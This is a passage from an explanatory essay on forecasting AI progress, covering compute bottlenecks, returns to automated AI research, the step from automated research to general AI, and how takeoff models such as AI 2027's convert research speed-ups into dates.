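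Forethought concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would not become a bottleneck until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. It gives a 10–40% chance that AI companies at some point increase their effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. The elasticity range rests mainly on a judgement informed by AI researchers, not on a measurement. Forethought judged that a ceiling below 10x, and probably one below 30x, is implausible given everything that abundant researchers could try.

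### What a doubling rules out

The faster pace at Anthropic provides some direct evidence. Davidson thinks it counts against the most extreme bottleneck position, which holds that extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. His reason is that the pace doubled without faster growth in training compute. He says the doubling doesn't test more moderate positions, where compute caps progress at several times today's pace, and he finds these more plausible.

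Cotra calculates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. The table uses the CES formula to show the labour uplift this would require, again assuming equal weights and experiment compute that stays on its old trend.

| Elasticity (σ) | Uplift needed for software 2.5 times as fast | Uplift needed for software 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3x | 9x |
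| 0.83 | 7.7x | 12x |
| 2/3 | 14x | 42x |
| 1/2 | impossible | impossible |

An elasticity of one half is ruled out because it would cap the speed-up at 2x. An elasticity of 0.83 is hard to distinguish from 1 because nobody knows whether the uplift at Anthropic is closer to 6x or 12x. Even two thirds remains possible if the uplift is a little higher than the staff polls suggest, though software progress would then already have used up more than half of its available speed-up.

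Davidson's inference depends on METR's attribution of the faster pace to AI. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for 44% of it, AI made software progress only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, and an elasticity of one half is possible again. The inference would also fail if Anthropic's experiment compute rose in step with its labour uplift, because raising both inputs by the same factor raises output by that factor at every elasticity. The doubling would then be no evidence of how well one input can replace the other.

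In its twelve-month outlook, METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks. Davidson counts this as only slight evidence against an early limit, because METR was not confident and Anthropic redacted part of the analysis. His overall view of the compute objection has changed only a little.

### Waiting for a model to train

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait while a new model trains. Suppose it spends six months on research for each model and then three months on the training run. If AI cut the research time to zero, each model would still take three months, so new models could arrive at most three times as often. Each might be a much bigger improvement than the last, but AI researchers could not use it to improve its successor until its training run had finished.

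More efficient training can shorten training runs. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, note that past algorithmic gains made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster as software improves. But a company has to choose how to use the gain. If its last run took three months and training becomes ten times as efficient, it can spend another three months on a run with ten times the effective compute, or train a model like the last one in nine days. It could also split the gain and get about three times the effective compute in four weeks.

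Companies can also avoid a full training run by training an existing model further. Chan and colleagues list this as a possible workaround, but say it is unclear how far any of the workarounds can go and that there is no direct evidence on the whole question. Training time seems unlikely to prevent the doubling or tripling of research speed that would bring general AI forward by years. It is a more serious obstacle to scenarios where several generations of AI follow one another within a few months.

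### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms improve efficiency much more in large models than in small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 arithmetic operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Extending the trend to runs of 10^23 operations gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000x, most of it from the Transformer and from one later change in how developers balance a model's size against the amount of training data.

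If this is typical, much of what looks like rapid software progress came from applying a few old ideas at increasing scale, so automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat it. They might also fail to notice the next Transformer, because its advantage would be small in any test they could run on those chips. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson considers a key crux of the debate to be whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones.

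Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula, in which *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose training compute is 100. Raising algorithm quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further does not increase capability until the company gets more chips.

They also reply that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected to keep scaling up and had little reason to look for anything else. Researchers who knew that their compute was fixed would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as some university groups already do. It is unknown whether enough such algorithms exist, but the history of a field with rapidly growing budgets can't show that there aren't enough.

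The evidence for scale dependence also has gaps. The largest experiments by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^18 operations, so the 20,000x figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. They did not account for better data or the extra training that developers now give a model after its main run. Epoch AI notes that AI improved a good deal in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

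Scale dependence matters less for when research is automated than for what happens afterwards. Until research is automated, companies are still adding chips, and each larger training run gets more out of the algorithms they already have. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures showing that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that growth slowed before AI could automate research, software progress would probably slow too, and forecasters who treat the two as independent would predict too early a date.

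## Whether faster research keeps feeding on itself

Even if automated researchers had all the chips they could use, they would start to run out of good ideas. The speed-up compounds only if better AI adds research capacity faster than improvements get harder to find.

### Why research gets harder

In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, as Chan and colleagues note, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If *A* is the quality of a technology (here, AI software) and *E* is the research labour that goes into it, then:

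growth rate of *A* = constant × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The exponent *β* sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *β* is 1 and the staff stays the same size, software improves at half the rate once it is twice as good. The exponent *λ* sets how much extra researchers help. Ord says *λ* is usually assumed to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *λ* is 0.7, doubling the staff makes research about 1.6 times as fast.

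In other fields the extra labour had to come from people, and the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. An AI workforce could grow much faster, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that, after full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the workforce 100-fold within months or years.

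### The threshold at *r* = 1

The *returns parameter*, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input, which is all the research done on the software so far. In Jones's equation, *r* corresponds to *λ*/*β*.

In the simplest case, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input per month grows in proportion to software efficiency.

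By the definition of *r*, one doubling of efficiency requires cumulative input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But twice as many AI researchers are now working on it, which halves the time:

time for a doubling = 2^(1/*r*) / 2 × time for the previous one = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the previous one

At *r* = 2, each doubling needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the workforce has doubled, so it takes 0.71 times as long. At *r* = 1, the growing workforce exactly offsets the growing difficulty, so each doubling takes the same time. At *r* = 0.8, each doubling needs 2.4 times as much research and takes 1.19 times as long.

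The table covers ten doublings of efficiency, roughly a thousandfold gain. The first doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months, the figure Chan and colleagues use for the recent pace of software progress.

| *r* | Each doubling, relative to the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 21 months | 9.2 years |
| 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 3.8 years |
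| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 1.6 months | 2.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6 days | 1.2 years |

At *r* = 2, all the doublings after the tenth would together take about two weeks, however many there were. Progress can't continue this way indefinitely, because software must eventually reach computational and physical limits, and *r* has to fall below 1 before then. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before that happens.

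The threshold is also higher if AI researchers need more chips for their experiments. Suppose that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that *r* measures the return to both together. With compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research input by only 1.41, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2.

### Estimates of *r*

When progress is steady, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubles every six months and research input doubles every nine months, *r* is 1.5. If a better measurement showed that research input had doubled every five months, *r* would be 0.83, and the forecast would switch from acceleration to slowdown.

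In a March 2025 paper for Forethought, Eth and Davidson compared efficiency gains in software with the growth of the research effort behind them. They concluded that a fully automated feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. But they had only rough proxies for research effort, and AI developers' computing power grew quickly over the same years.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research, measuring labour by the number of people who had published papers in each. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1. If *r* were 0.38, each doubling would take about three times as long as the one before.

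Chan and colleagues average these results to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With these values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

A *λ* of 1.40 is odd, however, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped one another far more than they got in one another's way. If *λ* were 1 and *r* had the same value, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump when AI takes over the research. If software progress then became eight times as fast, which is Forethought's median estimate, the further tenfold rise would take only about two months.

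The estimates of *r* could be wrong in either direction. The main reason to think they are too high is that labour and computing power grew together, so some gains attributed to researchers may also have needed more chips. If the estimates measure the combined return to labour and computing power, and the two matter equally, the threshold is 2 and all three central estimates are below it.

These estimates may be too low, mainly because of what they leave out. Most don't count the extra training that developers give a model after its main run, or better tools for using it. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equal to a larger number of weaker ones, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one.

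The estimates are also based on the efficiency of *training* a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can field depends on the efficiency of *running* one. Economists have checked equations like Jones's only against growth of a few percent a year. The available data suggest that *r* is above 1, but they are far too weak to support a forecast that depends on this.

### How short a cycle can get

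The doubling-time formula also assumes that improvements feed back continuously. In practice, AI researchers have to finish an improvement and put it into use before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of this cycle the *generation time* and argues that models of an intelligence explosion have neglected it.

In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, computers double in speed every two years until AI running on them takes over the work of improving them. The first doubling after that takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, so computers become infinitely fast by the end of the fourth year. This works only if the time needed for every part of the cycle, including manufacturing the new chips, also shrinks towards zero.

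Ord proves that if the time between generations has any minimum, growth can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential. He finds it plausible that the pace of progress would rise as machines replaced people, level off at a very high rate once the time between generations could get no shorter, and fall as the technology approached its limits. A forecaster who extrapolated from the initial rise would predict far too much progress afterwards.

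His analysis also limits what any measurement of *r* can establish. Whether growth runs away depends on returns at levels of capability that nobody has reached, so returns above 1 today are only modest evidence that it will, and returns below 1 are only modest evidence that it won't. Near the threshold, small measurement errors can reverse the prediction. (Ord uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, 1 + *λ* − *β*, but it crosses 1 at the same point.)

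He suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. That would also help forecasters, because the length of a training cycle is much easier to measure than the returns to research.

### Naam's missing explosion

Some of the disagreement about "recursive self-improvement" is only about what the term means. Two economists who work on the subject point out in a July 2026 research note for METR that some writers use it for any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help.

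In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway improvement, even with full automation. He estimates from current data that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive scores. Keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He saw no signs of acceleration in September 2026. He still expects AI to improve faster than almost any technology before it, and admits he could be the next forecaster to underestimate it.

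A chart accompanying his estimate draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who ask when acceleration would become *self-sustaining*, meaning that AI could keep speeding up progress without more human researchers or more training compute. They estimate very roughly that this requires research productivity to rise by about 15% for each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic would have met this condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

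They calculate that even the fourfold labour uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would mean a gain of only 9% per point. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Taken at face value, though, 9% is more than half of the threshold, so the gap is much smaller than Naam's gap of 5 to 10 times. If the gain per point is proportional to the logarithm of the uplift, Naam's gap corresponds to an uplift of only about 1.3x to 1.6x. That range was reasonable for the spring of 2026, when Ryan Greenblatt estimated Anthropic's uplift at about 1.55x.

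By the same arithmetic, an uplift of about 10x would have reached the threshold, and Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in the autumn is about that high. But Anthropic's models have also gained points on the index since the spring, so the increase in productivity is divided over more points. And if Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, the uplift is only about 2.2x and the loop is still well below the threshold.

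None of these comparisons is strong evidence. In the note for METR, the economists call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least sure how much a more capable model speeds up algorithmic progress, and Naam's estimate depends on that link more than on any other. They conclude that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration now looks weak. Less than six weeks after he published it, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled. His narrower claim that there is no *runaway* still holds, because a single doubling with disputed causes is not a runaway. The observed pace is also weak evidence of how strong the loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a number similar to an epidemic's reproduction number to compare the strength of AI's feedback with the rate at which research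 gets harder. In that model, improvements can start to amplify one another before anyone can see an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without any amplification.

His point about resources also stands. At a doubled pace, Anthropic needs a growing uplift just to avoid slowing down again. But an explosion can still happen while resource needs rise. Even at *r* = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but progress accelerates because AI supplies the extra research faster than the need for it grows.

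### Lambert's losses

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a more practical case in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, from March 2026. Runaway self-improvement requires models that can keep improving themselves, improvements that get bigger each time, and a process that doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He expects friction to keep all three conditions from being met. AI would still become central to building AI, but progress would look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

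Lambert's main reason is that AI can automate only narrow parts of the research. Agents are good at improving a single score, such as a model's error in predicting text, but a better score often fails to make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together without making the model worse elsewhere. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. As a doctoral student, he saw similar excitement about AutoML, a set of techniques for automatically searching for better model designs, but it never changed how he worked.

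He also expects each extra agent to add less than the last. One researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, and a few people might manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. People will also still compete for computing power, though he thinks this will slow research only slightly.

Evidence since March has weakened his argument about supervision more than his others. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. If agents can break a project into tasks themselves, a researcher no longer needs to come up with 300 tasks. The agents may still duplicate one another's ideas, so this removes only part of the loss.

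Whether Lambert's forecast of linear progress has failed depends on the scale used to measure progress. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in standard ratings but exponential in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The index that METR used for Anthropic works much like a chess rating, and steady progress on it is a straight line. METR found that the line had become nearly twice as steep. Lambert didn't predict that, but a line that steepens once and then stays straight would fit his view fairly well.

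Lambert's argument about narrow research has held up better. Anthropic's agents beat human researchers on an AI safety problem, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production models, which is very close to the failure he described. He also doubts that agents will find entirely new approaches, such as ways for models to keep learning after training, and the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't settle whether they will.

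Even so, Lambert thinks AI could soon be able to replace most remote workers, a common informal test for general AI. His argument is about what happens when AI improves AI, and it doesn't rule out general AI arriving early.

### Two conclusions from METR's findings

In November 2026, Davidson separated two conclusions that people were drawing from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The first is that AI will soon fully automate AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. He thinks the assessment is strong evidence for the first and moderate evidence for the second.

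The argument for near automation is that, if METR is right, AI already speeds up research more than Davidson had expected and is also improving faster. Less progress is therefore needed to reach automation, and AI is making that progress more quickly.

Runaway progress depends on a loop that works with a fixed stock of chips. More capable AI has to provide much more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort, and that effort has to produce still more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the link from capability to labour is much stronger than he had believed. Anthropic's models advanced as much as they would have in about two years at the old pace, and this apparently added far more labour than he would have expected.

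He changed his mind much less about the rest of the loop, partly because a shortage of computing power could still hold it back. Overall he thinks runaway progress "could still go either way", and he is less convinced of it than the AI Futures Project is.

Davidson argues that even someone who doubts that AI caused the faster pace can't simply dismiss it. If the extra progress didn't come from extra AI labour, he says, then ordinary research must have become more productive, which also strengthens the loop. He first published this argument on 12 November without exceptions, but by 18 November he had added one for the case in which hiring or experiment compute also grew much faster. Tadepalli thinks this is what happened at Anthropic. If that explanation is right, the doubling is much weaker evidence about any part of the loop.

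The difference in strength between the two conclusions seems justified. Forecasting full automation means extending an observable trend in abilities, perhaps over a short distance. Runaway progress is a forecast about how research will go through many more doublings without people or new chips. No company has done research under those conditions, and Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing throughout the period METR studied.

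### Early automation without an explosion

A forecast that AI will soon automate AI research doesn't require *r* to be above 1. Suppose full automation was two years away at the pace before the speed-up. It will arrive in one year if the pace has doubled and stays doubled, or in two if the speed-up vanishes tomorrow. The value of *r* can affect when between those dates it arrives, but both dates are early. Automation could also still be decades away even if *r* is well above 1, if today's methods turn out to be unsuited to the hardest parts of research.

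Progress after automation could also be very fast with *r* below 1. In his first version, Davidson expected automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the pace never accelerated further. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up, which would fit a decade of human research into each year, would bring many of the dangers of an explosion.

Software can improve a great deal even while the pace of progress falls steadily. Suppose automation makes software progress eight times as fast and *r* is 0.8. The first doubling of efficiency takes about 17 days instead of 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. The pace returns to its old level after about 21 months. By then, software is about 4,000 times as efficient as at the start, compared with about 25 times at the old pace, if chips have not become a bottleneck and software has that much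 room for improvement.

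## From automated AI research to general AI

Better AI software leads to general AI only if the improvement carries over to law, management, science and all other intellectual work. In the AI Futures Project's terms, this is the step from the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, treats this step as nearly automatic, because a company with a SAR can use it to build better AI.

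Tadepalli objects that people with late forecasts usually dispute the step from automated AI research to general AI. METR studied how quickly Anthropic improves its models, not whether automated AI research leads to other abilities. Someone who expected AI to automate AI research but stall before gaining those other abilities has no reason to change their mind because of METR's findings.

Faster research shortens only the research part of the step. Suppose that getting from SAR to TED-AI takes two years of research at the old pace, followed by a year of collecting data in hospitals, law firms and factories. Research at ten times the old pace cuts the total from 36 months to about 14, and even a hundred times the old pace cuts it only to about 12.

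### The case for a short step

Today's models need far more data than people do. Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026) that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. Bigger models wouldn't close the gap. Under one published scaling law (a formula relating a model's performance to its size and data), even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold. AI companies therefore plan to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers find a better way of learning.

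Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the fullest argument that this would work. It distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning method behind DeepMind's AlphaZero produced programs that mastered both games. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Automated researchers could develop a learning method on code and mathematics, test it on unfamiliar games and accounting software, and keep only what carries over.

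AI would then need only a little data from each job. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras, four months would give AI more than 300 years of experience. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year after a software intelligence explosion, rather than within a year of SAR. If a shortage of chips or ideas prevents the explosion, the better learning method could take much longer to arrive.

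Automated researchers could also build the training tasks that other fields lack. Patel thought in June that each skill required at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and marking schemes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) is more optimistic. He cites a study he helped pay for, which compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Data explained more of the progress than designs did, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better AI-generated text. AI researchers can do that work without expertise in any other field. But the study covers the early stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Expert-written tasks are mostly used later, so the study answers only part of Patel's earlier argument.

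Forethought expects some slowdown. AI that invents a new technique won't have millions of human-written explanations to learn it from. Training data also becomes harder to improve once it is as good as the best experts can make it. Forethought doubts that these problems would make the explosion take more than twice as long.

### The case for a long step

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that efficient learning doesn't help when there is nothing to learn from. The internet holds plenty of writing about running a company but hardly any record of the steps involved, whereas programmers left behind the code itself. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) compares most of AI's training to learning chess from commentary instead of games. His example is Dominion, a strategy game that Claude can write about persuasively but doesn't play very well.

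Recording people at work would fill some of the gap. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their job. He expects AI developers to need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt to fail, and such delays to add up to several years. Companies may also refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors. Forethought replies that a developer could train a separate model for each company's exclusive use, though AI would learn more slowly than it would from pooled data.

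Success is also hard to score. Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test that uses real programming problems. Automated researchers could similarly raise an AI's scores on a management test without making it a better manager. Some of the necessary information also doesn't exist yet. Nobody knows whether customers will want a new product until they have been able to buy it, so even a very intelligent simulator couldn't supply the answer.

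This is a strong argument against expecting AI to be expert in every job when it is first deployed, but a weaker one against expecting AI that learns a job as a new employee does. Reed doubts that automated researchers could recognise a good general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But a method that quickly learned unfamiliar games, accounting programs and government computer systems would already have passed a fairly wide test. Most of the remaining delay would come from getting access to workplaces and waiting for results.

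Reed also thinks automated researchers would be bad at finding entirely new approaches, and a much better learning method may well require one. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, predicts superhuman AI engineers within a few years, but doesn't expect them to make models "dramatically different in nature". But a SAR by definition matches the best human researchers, who sometimes find new approaches. If AI can't find them, SAR will arrive late, but the step from SAR to general AI could still be short.

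### Twenty times longer with cheap checks

Much of this dispute depends on how well AI works when its results are hard or expensive to check. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds half the time. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimates the horizon for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no new ideas. As of March 2026, he put it between a month and several years for publicly available models, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long.

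AI does well on these tasks because it can write tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. The AI's developer can also use these tests to train it. When Greenblatt had AI work this way on two very large software projects, it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them.

He also asked AI to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily, and it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. The result was also easy to check, but the AI was poor at finding ideas and choosing between them. Easy checking therefore helps most when many small fixes add up to a solution.

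Greenblatt estimated that AI's horizon was two to three times shorter on ordinary tasks inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. Together, his figures imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times longer on software projects that are easy to check than on ordinary company tasks. At that ratio, an AI that could complete half of the easily checked projects that take a year could complete half of the ordinary company tasks that take about a week. These are one researcher's rough estimates, and the horizons are much shorter if AI has to succeed nine times out of ten. But even a gap half as large would make performance on easily checked software a very poor guide to performance on other work.

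Greenblatt also distinguishes tasks that AI can check itself from tasks that only its developer can score, for instance during training. He thinks AI loses most of its advantage when it can't check its own work, and that the additional loss when the developer can't easily score the task either is much smaller. If so, paying experts to mark practice tasks in other fields would recover only a small part of the advantage.

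### The run of solved mathematical problems

In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open mathematical problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, then arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of internal Claude models.

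OpenAI had something to publish on only about 9% of the problems. That is an extraordinary success in mathematics, because people or computers can check proofs and discard the ones that fail. Errors that get through are also found quickly, and OpenAI withdrew three of the results and repaired fourteen within four days. A law firm could not use an AI that gave good advice 9% of the time if it had no way of telling which advice was good.

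Even in mathematics, AI has mostly answered questions that people had already asked. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) quotes Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can "ask powerful questions". Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want methods that work, and they can measure whether a method does.

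His reply is a good reason to expect SAR early, but it also suggests that the step from SAR to general AI will take longer. If AI can take over AI research without learning to choose good questions, it will still lack that skill for work where success is hard to measure. Patel says that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems (a set of open problems in mathematics) but can't edit his videos. He expects general ability to follow because better learning methods apply to every field, a claim Forethought also relies on.

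### Law, management and laboratory science

Computers can check some parts of legal work, such as whether the cases cited in a brief exist and whether a contract uses its terms consistently, so AI may soon handle very large jobs of this kind. But it can take years to find out whether a clause will survive a dispute, and nobody learns how a different clause would have done. Experts can mark practice contracts during training, but at work the AI would have to rely on its own judgement. Reed points out that AI already outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but is not close to practising law.

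Management provides even less feedback. The results of entering a new market take years to appear and also depend on luck and other decisions, and the company can't go back and try the alternative. But human managers learn from the same poor feedback. AI only has to manage better than they do, and it could learn from thousands of companies at once if they shared their records.

Laboratory science has good checks, but they are slow and expensive. AI can run a program's tests thousands of times a day, whereas cells take time to grow and patients take time to recover. Transformer gives the extreme example of AI having to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing. Solving mathematical problems doesn't remove these waits. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of OpenAI's 372 results, though he was sure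 that people who understood the ideas in them could eventually put some to practical use.

AI, like human scientists, has to wait for the results of experiments. It could therefore become better than any human scientist at choosing and interpreting experiments long before it cures a disease. Whether it would then count as general AI depends on the definition.

### How the definition changes the date

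Lifland and colleagues describe TED-AI as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The formal test in the AI Futures Project's model is easier, since AI has to automate only 95% of remote-work jobs and gets three months to prepare. An AI could pass without knowing any of those jobs in advance if it could learn them in that time. Much of the data collection that Reed describes could then happen after TED-AI arrives, which would delay the effect on employment but not the forecast date.

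Outperforming top experts at all cognitive tasks is harder than automating 95% of remote jobs, because the other 5% may include the work that is hardest to learn and score. Greenblatt worries that the test is weaker than its designers intended. For his own forecasts, he also requires that people would prefer the AI to the best human expert in every reasonably important field of research, as long as the work can be done remotely.

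Automating physical work also requires robots, factories and mines. Greenblatt forecasts when this will happen using Cotra's idea of *parity*, the point at which a field would be better off losing all its human workers than going back to the AI of 2020. The table shows his median dates from early 2026 beside hers. His date for TED-AI is his date for AI research plus the gap he reports between the two.

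| What AI has to do | Greenblatt | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Reach parity in AI research | Early 2031 | Early 2030 |
| Beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Second half of 2034 | – |
| Reach parity in industry, including physical work | Late 2034 | Mid-2032 |

Greenblatt's industrial milestone also includes fighting wars, which is one reason his date is later than Cotra's. He expects this milestone at about the same time as TED-AI, even though it includes physical work, because parity is a lower standard than beating the best experts. Both sets of dates are older than METR's assessment of Anthropic, so the order and spacing of the milestones are now more useful than the years.

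However, subtracting one median from another exaggerates the time between milestones. Greenblatt's medians for parity in AI research and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.75 years, assuming that parity comes before 2035. For example, if automating AI research and the step after it each have equal and independent chances of taking one, two or six years, the median for each is two years, but the median for both together is seven. Subtracting the medians would give five years for the second step, although its median is two.

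Most forecasts put full automation of all jobs later still. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 above 50%. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind puts it at about 20%, but his median for full automation is 2040.

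## How forecasting models turn a speed-up into a date

A reader can't tell which assumption produced a date like Kokotajlo's or Erdil's, so some forecasters write out their reasoning as a computer model. The models below all estimate how much progress remains before a milestone and divide it by a pace that rises as AI helps more with research. They differ mainly in how they measure the remaining progress and how much help they expect from AI.

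### Dividing a century by a multiplier

Two calculations support *AI 2027*. One forecasts when a company will have a superhuman coder, and the other forecasts how long it will then take to reach superintelligence.

For the period after the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, start from March 2027, the scenario's date for that milestone, and assume that training compute stops growing. They estimate how many years people would need to reach each later milestone without AI's help. They also give each milestone a multiplier, the number of times faster software improves once AI of that level is doing research. (They call it a progress multiplier, but unlike the progress multiplier defined earlier it leaves out gains from training compute.)

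They think people would need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. AI makes software progress 5 times as fast at the start of that step and 25 times as fast at the end. The multiplier grows by the same proportion with each equal amount of progress, so after a fraction *x* of the step it is 5 × 5^*x*. Adding up the time for each small piece of progress gives:

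calendar time = 4 years × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 ≈ 0.40 years

Going from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher would take nearly five months. Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher, which lowers the median to about four months and puts the superhuman researcher's arrival in July 2027.

The same formula reproduces their medians for the later steps. A *superintelligent AI researcher* exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median human researchers.

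| Step | Years for people alone | Multiplier, start to end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5x to 25x | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25x to 250x | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250x to 2,000x | 1.9 months |

With the speed-up, 118 years of human research would take about ten months. The full simulation gives a slightly longer median, about a year, because medians of skewed estimates don't simply add up. These estimates are very uncertain. For the last step, the 80% interval for how long humans alone would take runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

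The 19 years come from an assumption about diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that it takes ten years of research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher and five more to match its best. Those five years raise the total research done from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. The next step is twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 twice, raising it to about 34 years, or 19 more. If matching the best researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same rule would give 60 years instead of 19, and the step would last eleven months instead of under four.

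The multipliers are based on even less data. To get 5x, the forecasters guessed how much a superhuman coder would speed up research in several ways, such as letting a company give all its chips to its most urgent project (1.5x to 3x) and catching bugs before they ruin an experiment (1.2x to 2x). Multiplying the guesses gave 5.8x, which they rounded down. The same approach gave 417x for a superhuman researcher, but they rejected that figure because it felt too high.

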